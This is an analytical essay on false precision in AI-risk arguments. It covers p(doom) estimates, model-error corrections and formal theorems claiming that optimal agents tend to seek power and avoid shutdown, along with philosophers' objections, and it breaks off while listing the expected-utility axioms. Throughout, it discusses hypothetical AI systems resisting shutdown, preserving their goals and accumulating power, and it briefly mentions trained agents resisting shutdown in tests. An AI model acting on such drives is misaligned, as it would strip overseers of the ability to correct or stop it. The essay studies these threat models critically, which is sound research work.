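# False precision in AI risk: formal models and numerical probabilities

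## Precision, accuracy and what a formal result can establish

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In August 2026 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 20% and told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is making "a wild guess", as Scribner reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

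Much of the argument about AI risk is mathematical. Some researchers think AI systems more capable than people could escape human control or give someone the means to kill large numbers of people. They fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. There are no past cases to count, so people on every side use other methods. They prove theorems, such as the power-seeking theorems, which show that most goals in a defined set favour actions that keep more options open. They model an idealised agent, usually one that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value, and use its behaviour to draw conclusions about advanced AI. They also state probabilities, as Hinton did.

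Formal models and numerical probabilities can both lead to false precision, which means stating a claim more exactly than the evidence or method behind it supports. Estimates of how long it takes to drive to the airport show how this differs from inaccuracy, vagueness and honest uncertainty. Someone who has made the trip once, in light traffic, and says it takes 43 minutes and 20 seconds is being falsely precise. Someone who says 15 minutes, when most drivers need 45, is inaccurate. "A fair while" is vague because it would fit almost any journey. "Between 35 minutes and an hour, depending on traffic" expresses honest uncertainty because the range is about as wide as the driver's experience warrants, and a two-hour trip would still count against it.

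The falsely precise driver might turn out to be right to the second, but only by luck. A claim is falsely precise when it is more exact than its support justifies, whether or not it matches the facts. So a critic who shows that someone's 10% estimate is falsely precise has not shown that the risk is higher or lower than 10%.

The number of decimal places is a poor test of false precision. A figure of 10% is too precise if the evidence doesn't let us distinguish 1% from 40%, whereas 16.67% is appropriate for one face of a fair die. Much depends on what the speaker means by the figure. *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, an article from the Austrian outlet news.at, reports that Hinton set himself apart from people who say zero and people who say 99%, and used his range of 10 to 20% to convey that the possibility is serious. Understood that way, the range claims rather little, but it becomes falsely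 precise when a listener treats 10 and 20 as measured endpoints.

### From assumptions to the world

A formal argument about the world uses the rules of mathematics or logic to derive a result from assumptions. That result is still about symbols. Drawing a conclusion about the world from it requires bridge premises, which are claims that link a term in the formal model to something outside it. One such premise might be that "power", as a theorem defines it, corresponds to control over people.

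Asteroid impacts show how well a formal model can support a risk estimate. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, treat them as the exception among extinction risks. Researchers have records of thousands of small impacts. They assume a regular relation between the energy of an impact and how often impacts of that energy occur, and from it they derive the frequency of large impacts that nobody has ever observed. The bridge premise is that an impact above a certain energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and cause agriculture to collapse worldwide. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics support this premise.

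Narayanan and Kapoor also describe attempts to predict how much computation a machine would need to match human intelligence. Forecasters assume that it would need roughly as many operations as a human brain, then estimate the brain's operations. The arithmetic may be flawless, but the step from "as many operations as a brain" to "as capable as a person" is a bridge premise with far less support than the one about dust. Even if it holds, the result has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the machine.

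A valid proof guarantees that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The conclusion is therefore at least as likely as all the premises being true together, but the proof gives it no support beyond that. Suppose an argument has five independent premises, including any bridge premises, and each is 90% likely to be true. The probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The conclusion may still be true in the other 41% of cases, but for reasons outside the proof. Rechecking the derivation would not raise the 59%, which depends only on the premises.

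*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on risk estimates from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, includes Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth among its historical cases. Kelvin calculated from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. His assumptions left out, among other things, heat from radioactive decay, which nobody yet knew about.

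A model can be adequate even if some of its assumptions are false. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system at the precision the question requires. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for describing the orbitals of electrons. A climate model that gets only the global temperature right may answer some questions, but it is inadequate for predicting the well-being of future generations, which depends on local temperature and rainfall. So "real AI systems are not like that" is a weak objection to a theorem or an idealised agent. A critic has to identify a feature the idealisation omits and show that including it changes the conclusion.

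### Frequencies, credences and p(doom)

A car insurer who gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident this year has counted accidents among similar drivers and found that about 5 in 100 had one. The 5% is a frequency, and the similar drivers are the reference class, the past cases from which the insurer estimates it. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a 10% credence in an AI catastrophe thinks it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. Frequencies and credences follow the same arithmetic and are both written as percentages, so a reader used to frequencies can easily mistake a credence for one.

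Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI rest on subjective judgement. They write that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from a reference class, by deduction from a trusted model, or by subjective judgement. They find that none of the available reference classes (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths) bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and they find no trustworthy model either. When they reissued the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that these estimates, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts people encounter, are "not the result of a validated model or method".

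That description seems right, but it settles less than it might appear to. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same contrast using the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers commonly have to derive imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgement, and they have nothing better to use when doing nothing is itself one of the options. On this view, the engineers' probabilities differ from those for AI in degree. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about reference classes. People still dispute how much evidence supports this particular credence, which can't be determined from the percentage alone.

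A p(doom) percentage also doesn't specify which outcome it refers to. People in the field use the term informally for someone's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an event that killed billions would fall short of extinction if anyone survived, and that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses a separate term, p(catastrophe), for the probability of an incident that kills perhaps 1% or more of the population, which he considers much more likely than extinction.

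Surveys can combine extinction and disempowerment in a single question. One large survey of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. A respondent who thinks extinction is nearly impossible but permanent disempowerment is quite likely could answer 30%, and a careless reader would take that to mean a 30% chance that everyone dies.

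An estimate of p(doom) needs a deadline because, as Marcus points out, the probability of human extinction is one over a long enough time. He suggests a hundred years. The deadline can also change when an estimate is reported. In the September 2026 dispute over a 10% figure, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic wrote of extinction within the next decade, but the summary at the top of the L.A. Times report, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reads "this decade", which ends years earlier.

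When people give a p(doom), the assumption they most often leave out is how humanity will respond to the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts, shows how much this assumption affects the estimates. The experts considered the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by 2030. They put that chance above 10% for 18 of the risks under business as usual, but for only five with pragmatic mitigations in place. A p(doom) with no stated policy could refer to either scenario or be an average over both. Hinton told news.at that his figure also expresses the thought that humanity will probably be fine if it does the right thing.

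It may be impossible to define a "no response" baseline for AI, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued in a comment. We can ask how much risk an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to deflect it. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them sell, so it is hard to describe a world where AI keeps getting more capable and nobody does safety work.

Conditional probabilities, which give the probability of one claim if another is true, clear up some of the confusion. Marcus distinguishes the chance of doom given superintelligence from the chance of catastrophe given widespread use of AI. Someone might put the chance of doom at 20% if superintelligence arrives this century, give its arrival even odds, and see no other route to doom. Their unconditional probability of doom is then 10%. Someone else whose unconditional probability is 20% may agree about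 how dangerous superintelligence would be and just be more confident that it will arrive.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose now that a number does come out of a model. Ord and colleagues observe that the model gives the probability of a catastrophe on the supposition that the argument behind the model is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability that people want is then

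P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million, the chance that its argument contains a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the risk if it is flawed is 1%. The case where the argument is sound adds almost exactly one in a million to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and ten of the eleven come from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so making the model's figure more exact would barely change the total.

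Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so 1 in 1,000 is probably not too pessimistic. They divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Kelvin's error was in his theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

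Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One analysis used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument. It did have a flaw, because it relied on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets perished. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was lower, but the people who switched the machine on could not have known that. For a later collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records a physicist's spoken remark that the chance of a black-hole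 disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support such a number.

Ord and colleagues designed their correction for tiny probabilities and expected it to matter little for moderate ones, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. That holds when a flaw in the model is very unlikely, but models of AI catastrophe lack the track record of particle physics. Suppose a model gives a 5% risk and has a 60% chance of being sound. If the risk is 1% when the model is wrong, the total is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%, which is 3.4%. If it is 30%, the total is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30%, which is 15%. The model contributes three percentage points in both cases. The rest comes from a guess about the risk if the model is wrong, and that guess determines whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate. The correction nearly always raises a one-in-a-billion estimate, because almost any alternative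 is higher.

The formula's P(A) has to come from judgement because, as Narayanan and Kapoor put it, no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. Even the most technical estimate therefore relies on a credence. This could lead to a regress, with doubts about the doubts. Ord and colleagues apply the worry to their own paper. Suppose a report gives a probability of one in a billion, which their method would revise to one in a million. Even with a 90% chance that the method is mistaken, the revised probability is still about one in ten million. They also suggest making progress by adding independent arguments. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that microscopic black holes would decay, that stable ones would be unlikely to stay electrically neutral in the way a disaster requires, and that any dangerous enough to consume the Earth quickly would already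 have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail together for a disaster to happen.

### What formalisation is for

Despite these limits, explicit arguments are still more useful than adjectives because others can correct them. Tegmark and Bostrom could find the gap in the collider argument because its steps were written out, whereas a bare statement that strange matter was "most unlikely" would have given them no reasoning to check.

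Numbers also make contradictions easier to see. Someone who assigns a probability of 10% to human extinction from AI by 2040 and 6% to existential catastrophe from the same cause by the same date has made a mistake, since every extinction is an existential catastrophe. If the same person said only that extinction is a real danger and existential catastrophe is rather unlikely, the mistake would be easy to miss.

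Formalisation can also show people what they disagree about. Suppose the 3.4% and the 15% above came from two analysts. They could argue for a long time about the model, even though they agree on it completely and differ only in what they expect if it fails. Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student working on such estimates whom Marcus quotes, finds that it is often very hard to find out where experts disagree. He values remarks of the form "if I agreed with you on A, I'd agree with you on B", and recommends splitting a question like p(doom) into parts so that machine-learning experts can answer some and economists others.

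Englander, though, would start with the decision that the number is meant to inform. If a government would do the same thing at any probability between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, he sees no need for a more precise estimate.

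## Theorems that say AI systems will seek power

Some things are useful whatever you want. Money helps a person travel, study or raise a family, and staying alive helps with almost everything. In 2012 Nick Bostrom applied this observation to AI. He claimed that certain means would make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and later writers often call everything on the list power.

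Bostrom combined the thesis with another claim, that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. If both are true, people have reason to fear a very capable AI system even when they don't know what its goal is. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine whose only task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. It might turn the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware.

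In this form the thesis is vague, because "wide range" and "probably" have no definite meaning. Critics also suspected its supporters of projecting human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues replaced the vague terms with definitions and proved theorems about them. Most later theorems on power-seeking build on this work.

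### Shutdown or the room

A small example illustrates the main idea. A machine must choose between shutting down for good and entering a room, where it can settle permanently in either of two states, A or B. Its reward function, the rule that represents its goal, depends only on where the machine ends up. The function assigns 3 to shutdown, 1 to A and 2 to B, so the machine shuts down.

The same three numbers can go to the three end states in six ways, and each way represents a different goal.

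| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Room |

None of the goals includes a wish to survive, but four of the six favour the room because it contains two of the three places where the highest number can fall.

Turner and colleagues generalise this count to Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. The model has a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state, perhaps with some randomness. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. If it visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the total value is

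R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step, while one with γ near 1 gives substantial weight to rewards many steps away. At γ = 1 the sum can grow without limit, so Turner and colleagues use the average reward per step over an infinite future, as the machine above does. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy is one that achieves the highest possible value.

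They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let V\*(s, γ) be the value that an optimal policy achieves from state s with a given reward function R, and let D be a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions drawn from D, of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The definition leaves out the reward of the current state because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns a discounted total into something like a reward per step. Suppose that under D each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A machine that has shut down gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A machine in the doorway of the room can choose the larger of two such rewards, which averages 2/3, so by this measure it has more power than the machine that has shut down.

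But the figures depend on D. If D contains only a goal that rewards shutdown, then shutdown gives the agent as much power as any state could. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds whatever distribution one starts with, and this is where the count comes in. They take any D and form all its permutations, which are the distributions one gets by changing which states receive which rewards. They then write

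f₁ ≥most f₂

when, for every D, at least as many of its permutations make f₁ greater than f₂ as make it smaller. This "most" is weaker than the everyday word because it allows a tie. To rule out a general tie, they show separately that the reverse statement fails when one side has strictly more options.

Write F(s) for the set of futures open to an agent in state s, each recorded as a discounted count of its visits to every state. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future available from s′ into one available from s. The result about power is then:

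If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

The companion result is about behaviour. Let P(a, γ) be the probability, under D, that action a is optimal. Suppose the futures that follow action a contain a copy of those that follow action a′, and the agent can reach the places in question only by taking one of these actions now. Then:

P(a, γ) ≥most P(a′, γ).

In words, states with more options tend to give more power, and actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. The proofs use the fact that if a reward function makes shutdown the best choice in the small case, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes the room the best choice. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so those that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour the room.

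A further result covers shutdown directly. Agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any one state where they could stay for ever, if they have other such states to choose from. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. In one position, going left leads to death and a single "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run futures. With the game's rules held fixed, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

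The tendency comes from the layout of the environment, which answers the criticism that Bostrom's thesis attributes a human fear of death to the machine.

The definitions also let us check whether the result is trivial. Turner had discovered early on that one of his results was partly tautological, and the theory would be empty if "power" just meant "whatever an optimal agent goes for". The final paper gives a counterexample. In a small environment with random rewards, one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, yet the action leading to less power is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful position is a detour for most goals. Acting optimally therefore doesn't always mean seeking power, and it takes a proof to show when it does.

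### How many states is shutdown?

The table lists permutations of one set of numbers. Suppose instead that we know nothing about the machine's goal and represent our ignorance by drawing the three rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. The highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the three places, so the probability that the room leads to it is 2/3. That looks like a forecast that a machine with an unknown goal has a 67% chance of avoiding shutdown.

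The probabilities change if we describe the same choice in more detail. Before it powers down, the machine can set a dial to any of eight positions, and we count each position as a separate end state. Two of the ten end states are now in the room, so the probability that the best one is in the room falls to 2/10. Shutdown now also gives the machine more power than the room does, because the best of eight draws from 0 to 1 is 8/9 on average, compared with 2/3 for the room. If we instead divided the room into 98 end states and left shutdown as one, the probability that the best one is in the room would be 98/99.

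The probability changed between these calculations, although nobody learned anything new about the machine. If the machine doesn't care about the dial, so that every goal gives all eight positions the same reward, there are effectively three draws again and the probability returns to 2/3. Counting each state separately assumes that the machine is as likely to care about the difference between two dial positions as about the difference between shutdown and the room. The theorem contains no information about whether this is true, so whoever draws up the list of states has to supply it.

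The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this into an objection he calls the Dreamland problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. There the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it.

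A defender could accept that conclusion, but then the danger isn't what Thorstad calls durable, because engineers could remove it by giving their systems a Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it requires abandoning the method of counting states, which was also the reason for expecting the agent to avoid an ordinary shutdown.

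The objection succeeds against anyone who infers a probability from the theorem. The theorem still holds for any list of states that meets its conditions. The objection also doesn't show that real systems would accept shutdown, since Dreamland is as artificial as the case it replaces.

Thorstad's other objection to the count is that permutations are "motivationally inert". The machine in the small case shuts down because its goal ranks shutdown first. It would have gone into the room under four other goals, but that does not affect what it does. The count would matter if the machine could easily have ended up with one of those goals, but the model does not cover how agents acquire goals. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but he denies that he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail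 and murder to the list increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit a crime.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They concede in a footnote that some permutations may be likelier than others in practice. They argue that without prior information one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when their conditions hold, but add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. So "most" in the theorem doesn't mean the same thing as "most" in a claim about future AI systems. To get from one to the other, we need a premise about training, which can't come from the mathematics. Thorstad's example doesn't provide that premise either. He can rely on his own upbringing, but people on both sides of this debate disagree about how reliably training gives an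 AI system the values its developers intend.

### Where the proofs stop applying

Several limits are more technical, and they are easiest to see in the final paper's own conditions.

Randomness can stop the theorems from applying, because they require an exact copy of one set of futures inside another. Suppose the machine reaches shutdown with certainty, but each attempt to settle in A has a 1% chance of landing it in B, and vice versa. Relabelling can't turn a certain outcome into a 99% one, so the theorem no longer applies, even though four of the six permutations still favour the room. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" environments to future work.

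The shutdown result is about where an agent stays for ever, and it treats shutdown like any other place to stay. In the small case, four of six permutations also avoid A. If a robot could idle in the centre of a room, the result implies that it tends not to remain at that exact spot, but it may well pass through. Shutdown differs only because an agent can't pass through it and carry on. The proof covers agents that maximise average reward over an infinite future. Turner and colleagues show that an action which gains power at γ = 1 also gains power when γ is slightly lower, but they leave open whether such actions are still optimal for most goals.

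If a patient agent can immediately undo an action, the action hardly affects its power. When an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, its power in those states differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. For patient agents, the theory is therefore mainly about actions that can't be undone. Shutdown and destruction are irreversible, but much of what people mean by gaining power, such as earning money or winning an argument, can be reversed.

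These results apply to optimal policies in a finite environment where the agent can see the complete state. Real systems see only part of their surroundings, and training rarely makes them optimal. The definition of power also doesn't depend on whether the agent knows which policy is best. By this definition, a lottery ticket buyer has the power to win because some policy picks the winning ticket, although no buyer knows which ticket that is. An appendix to the paper offers a version of power that depends on the best policy the agent knows about.

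Turner and colleagues say their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The theorems don't establish this conjecture, which is what people worried about AI care about most.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Even if the theorem applied perfectly to a real system, the argument for catastrophe would still be far from complete. Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis, the second inferred from the first. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals achieve those goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit: many intelligent agents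 are likely to pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people would accept control of the whole world. So goal realisation can be true even if hardly anyone pursues power to a catastrophic degree.

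Turner and colleagues' result on shutdown is closest to goal pursuit, and Thorstad accuses them of shifting the premise. Resistance to shutdown matters most once a system is already doing something terrible, because it addresses the objection that people could just turn it off. It doesn't explain why the system would start doing something terrible.

The charge seems fair, though it makes resistance to shutdown sound more harmless than it is. A system that resisted every attempt to turn it off would be a serious problem, even though this fault is much smaller than a wish to rule. But concluding that humans would lose control requires further premises about how far the system would go and whether it could succeed.

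The word "power" makes this step look smaller than it is, because in the theorem it means the average value an agent could achieve over many goals. Turner and colleagues note that, by their results, optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase because breaking it reduces the available options, so leaving a vase intact is power-seeking in their sense. An agent that puts itself in a better position to save whales also gains this kind of power. Whether it takes power from others is a separate question, and Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

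An agent can have "power" in the theorem's sense without taking any from others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them proposed. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. People and badly designed AI systems may well be in that position, but this is an additional assumption, and "power" in the theorem amounts to control over people only if it holds.

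### What can be predicted about an agent with random goals

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Gallow, examines what follows from complete ignorance about an agent's goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely than another to please her, and learning how much she values one outcome gives no information about how much she values the others. Sia can also have desires about how she reaches an outcome. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might dislike interrupting the calculation to seize the world's computers.

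When Sia makes a single choice between two actions with different consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. So not knowing her desires gives no reason to expect her to choose survival, resources or technology in such a case. But Gallow finds three biases.

If Sia has at least three options and her desires follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat likelier to pick actions that leave less to chance. An action that could lead to many outcomes has an expected value that averages over them, so it is rarely extreme. An action whose outcome is certain is more often the best option or the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, Sia has three actions that leave different amounts to chance, and she picks them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

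Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or accept new desires that will make her choose a. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes by her present standards, while changing them gives her only one possible outcome. When the values of all three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3, for the same reason that she was more likely to choose the room than shutdown.

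Her third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for any of nine others on later days, the best of the ten is probably one of the later nine.

Gallow shows that this last bias, the closest thing in his analysis to Turner and colleagues' theorem, is not a bias towards survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. All else equal, random desires make her much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of her possible plans begin with playing. Gallow adds that a world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, because agents keep forcing decisions on one another. He also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example,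 people asked for a number up to a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever pick either.

Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis. He also considers an agent with random goals. He assumes that it maximises expected utility, and he measures its power by the range of outcomes whose probabilities it can influence. If one position allows everything that another allows and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. With some idealisation, survival and free information fit this pattern, and money might too. The agent may even take a risk to reach the stronger position.

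Real choices usually close off some possibilities and open others, and then the comparison can break down. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In another, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. It is unclear which position gives the agent more power.

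Suppose an agent is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0. Its expected value is 1 in the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second. For an agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, the values are 1/3 and 1/2, so the two agents rank the positions differently. Tarsney proves more generally that no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict what an agent with random goals will tend to choose. Predicting the choice in such cases requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

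He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position serves any goal better, so the difficulty in ranking positions disappears. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If future AI systems have a good chance of obtaining it, instrumental convergence may predict their behaviour quite well, unless they would have to give up a lot to attempt it or can expect something almost as good without it. If there are many competing powers, as there are now, it may predict very little.

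That exception is important because the scenarios that worry people most involve one system far more capable than everyone else. But the theorem's relevance then depends on a forecast about how AI development will go. Tarsney also doesn't argue that random goals are a sensible model of an AI system that people have trained. He does point out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

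### Does the argument need a theorem?

Supporters of the argument have tried to remove some of the assumptions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement that agents be optimal. They required only that a decision-making procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it to a different outcome. A machine that picks its best option 90% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin still favours the room in four of the six cases above. Turner writes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that useful training processes are often retargetable, and that a greater share of settings leads to power-seeking as the power at stake increases.

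That addresses the objection that real systems aren't optimal, but not Thorstad's objection about counting, because the share of possible settings that lead to power-seeking isn't the probability that developers will end up with one of them.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed training more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, which excludes goals that training would have corrected. They showed that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent that had learned one of these goals was likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But many goals can fit the same rewards, and the result still depends on how likely training is to produce each one.

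Another defence is that the worry about power-seeking doesn't depend on a theorem. The researcher Joe Carlsmith, as quoted by Tarsney, wrote that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". On this view, the worry requires only that a very capable system has an objective its developers didn't intend and that people stand in its way.

Thorstad replies that an unintended objective can be trivial. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't disempower humanity to get more of it. The argument requires systems that care so little about people, or so much about something else, that they would accept humanity's disempowerment. He grants that training produces strange goals. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he sees no example that comes close to the degree of misalignment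 the argument requires, and many of the examples involve very simple systems.

He also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how a system would act. Turner had already answered a similar point in his thesis by arguing that an AI system may know what people want and still not do it. But the exchange does show that a capable system needn't misunderstand an instruction as crudely as systems do in the old thought experiments.

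Turner's thesis also gives a probability that its theorems don't support. He wrote that, unless the field changed course, there was about a 70% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, and said he wouldn't lay out the full case for this claim. None of his theorems includes a date or the probability that anyone will build the systems it describes. Because the 70% appears a few pages before several chapters of proofs, a reader could easily think it was derived from them.

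Turner has since changed his mind about what such proofs can support. He now says he misdirected thousands of hours into power-seeking theorems, and he jokes that his two papers on them make him an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. He mainly criticizes the argument that training will probably produce deceptive AI systems because there are more possible deceptive systems than honest ones. By the same reasoning, neural networks should never learn to add. A network trained on 992 addition problems could fit all of them and get almost every other sum wrong, and far more functions do this than add correctly. Yet trained networks do learn to add. Turner still worries about people who deliberately build autonomous agents for large projects, about misuse by states and about power concentrated in opaque automated systems.

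Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related criticism in a January 2026 essay. He takes the risk from powerful AI seriously, but he objected that the argument from general incentives to inevitable power-seeking contains many hidden assumptions and isn't a proof. The theorems did make several of those assumptions explicit. Thorstad could construct Dreamland because Turner and colleagues had written down exactly what they were counting.

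The behavior of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 is a different kind of evidence. It comes from particular trained systems with particular tasks, so it bears on what training produces, which is the question the theorems leave open. An agent resisting shutdown or complying in a test neither confirms nor refutes a count over permutations.

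## Models of AI as a maximiser of expected utility

The power-seeking theorems assume that an agent has a numerical goal and pursues it well. The usual argument that an AI system will do this rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They showed that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, its choices can be described as maximising expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of numbers assigned to the possible outcomes. Many writers on AI risk have argued that a sufficiently capable system will meet these conditions because otherwise someone could cheat it out of its money.

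### What the theorem proves

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
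- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to an equal chance of Y, provided it gets the same thing otherwise. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee if the alternative is water in both cases.
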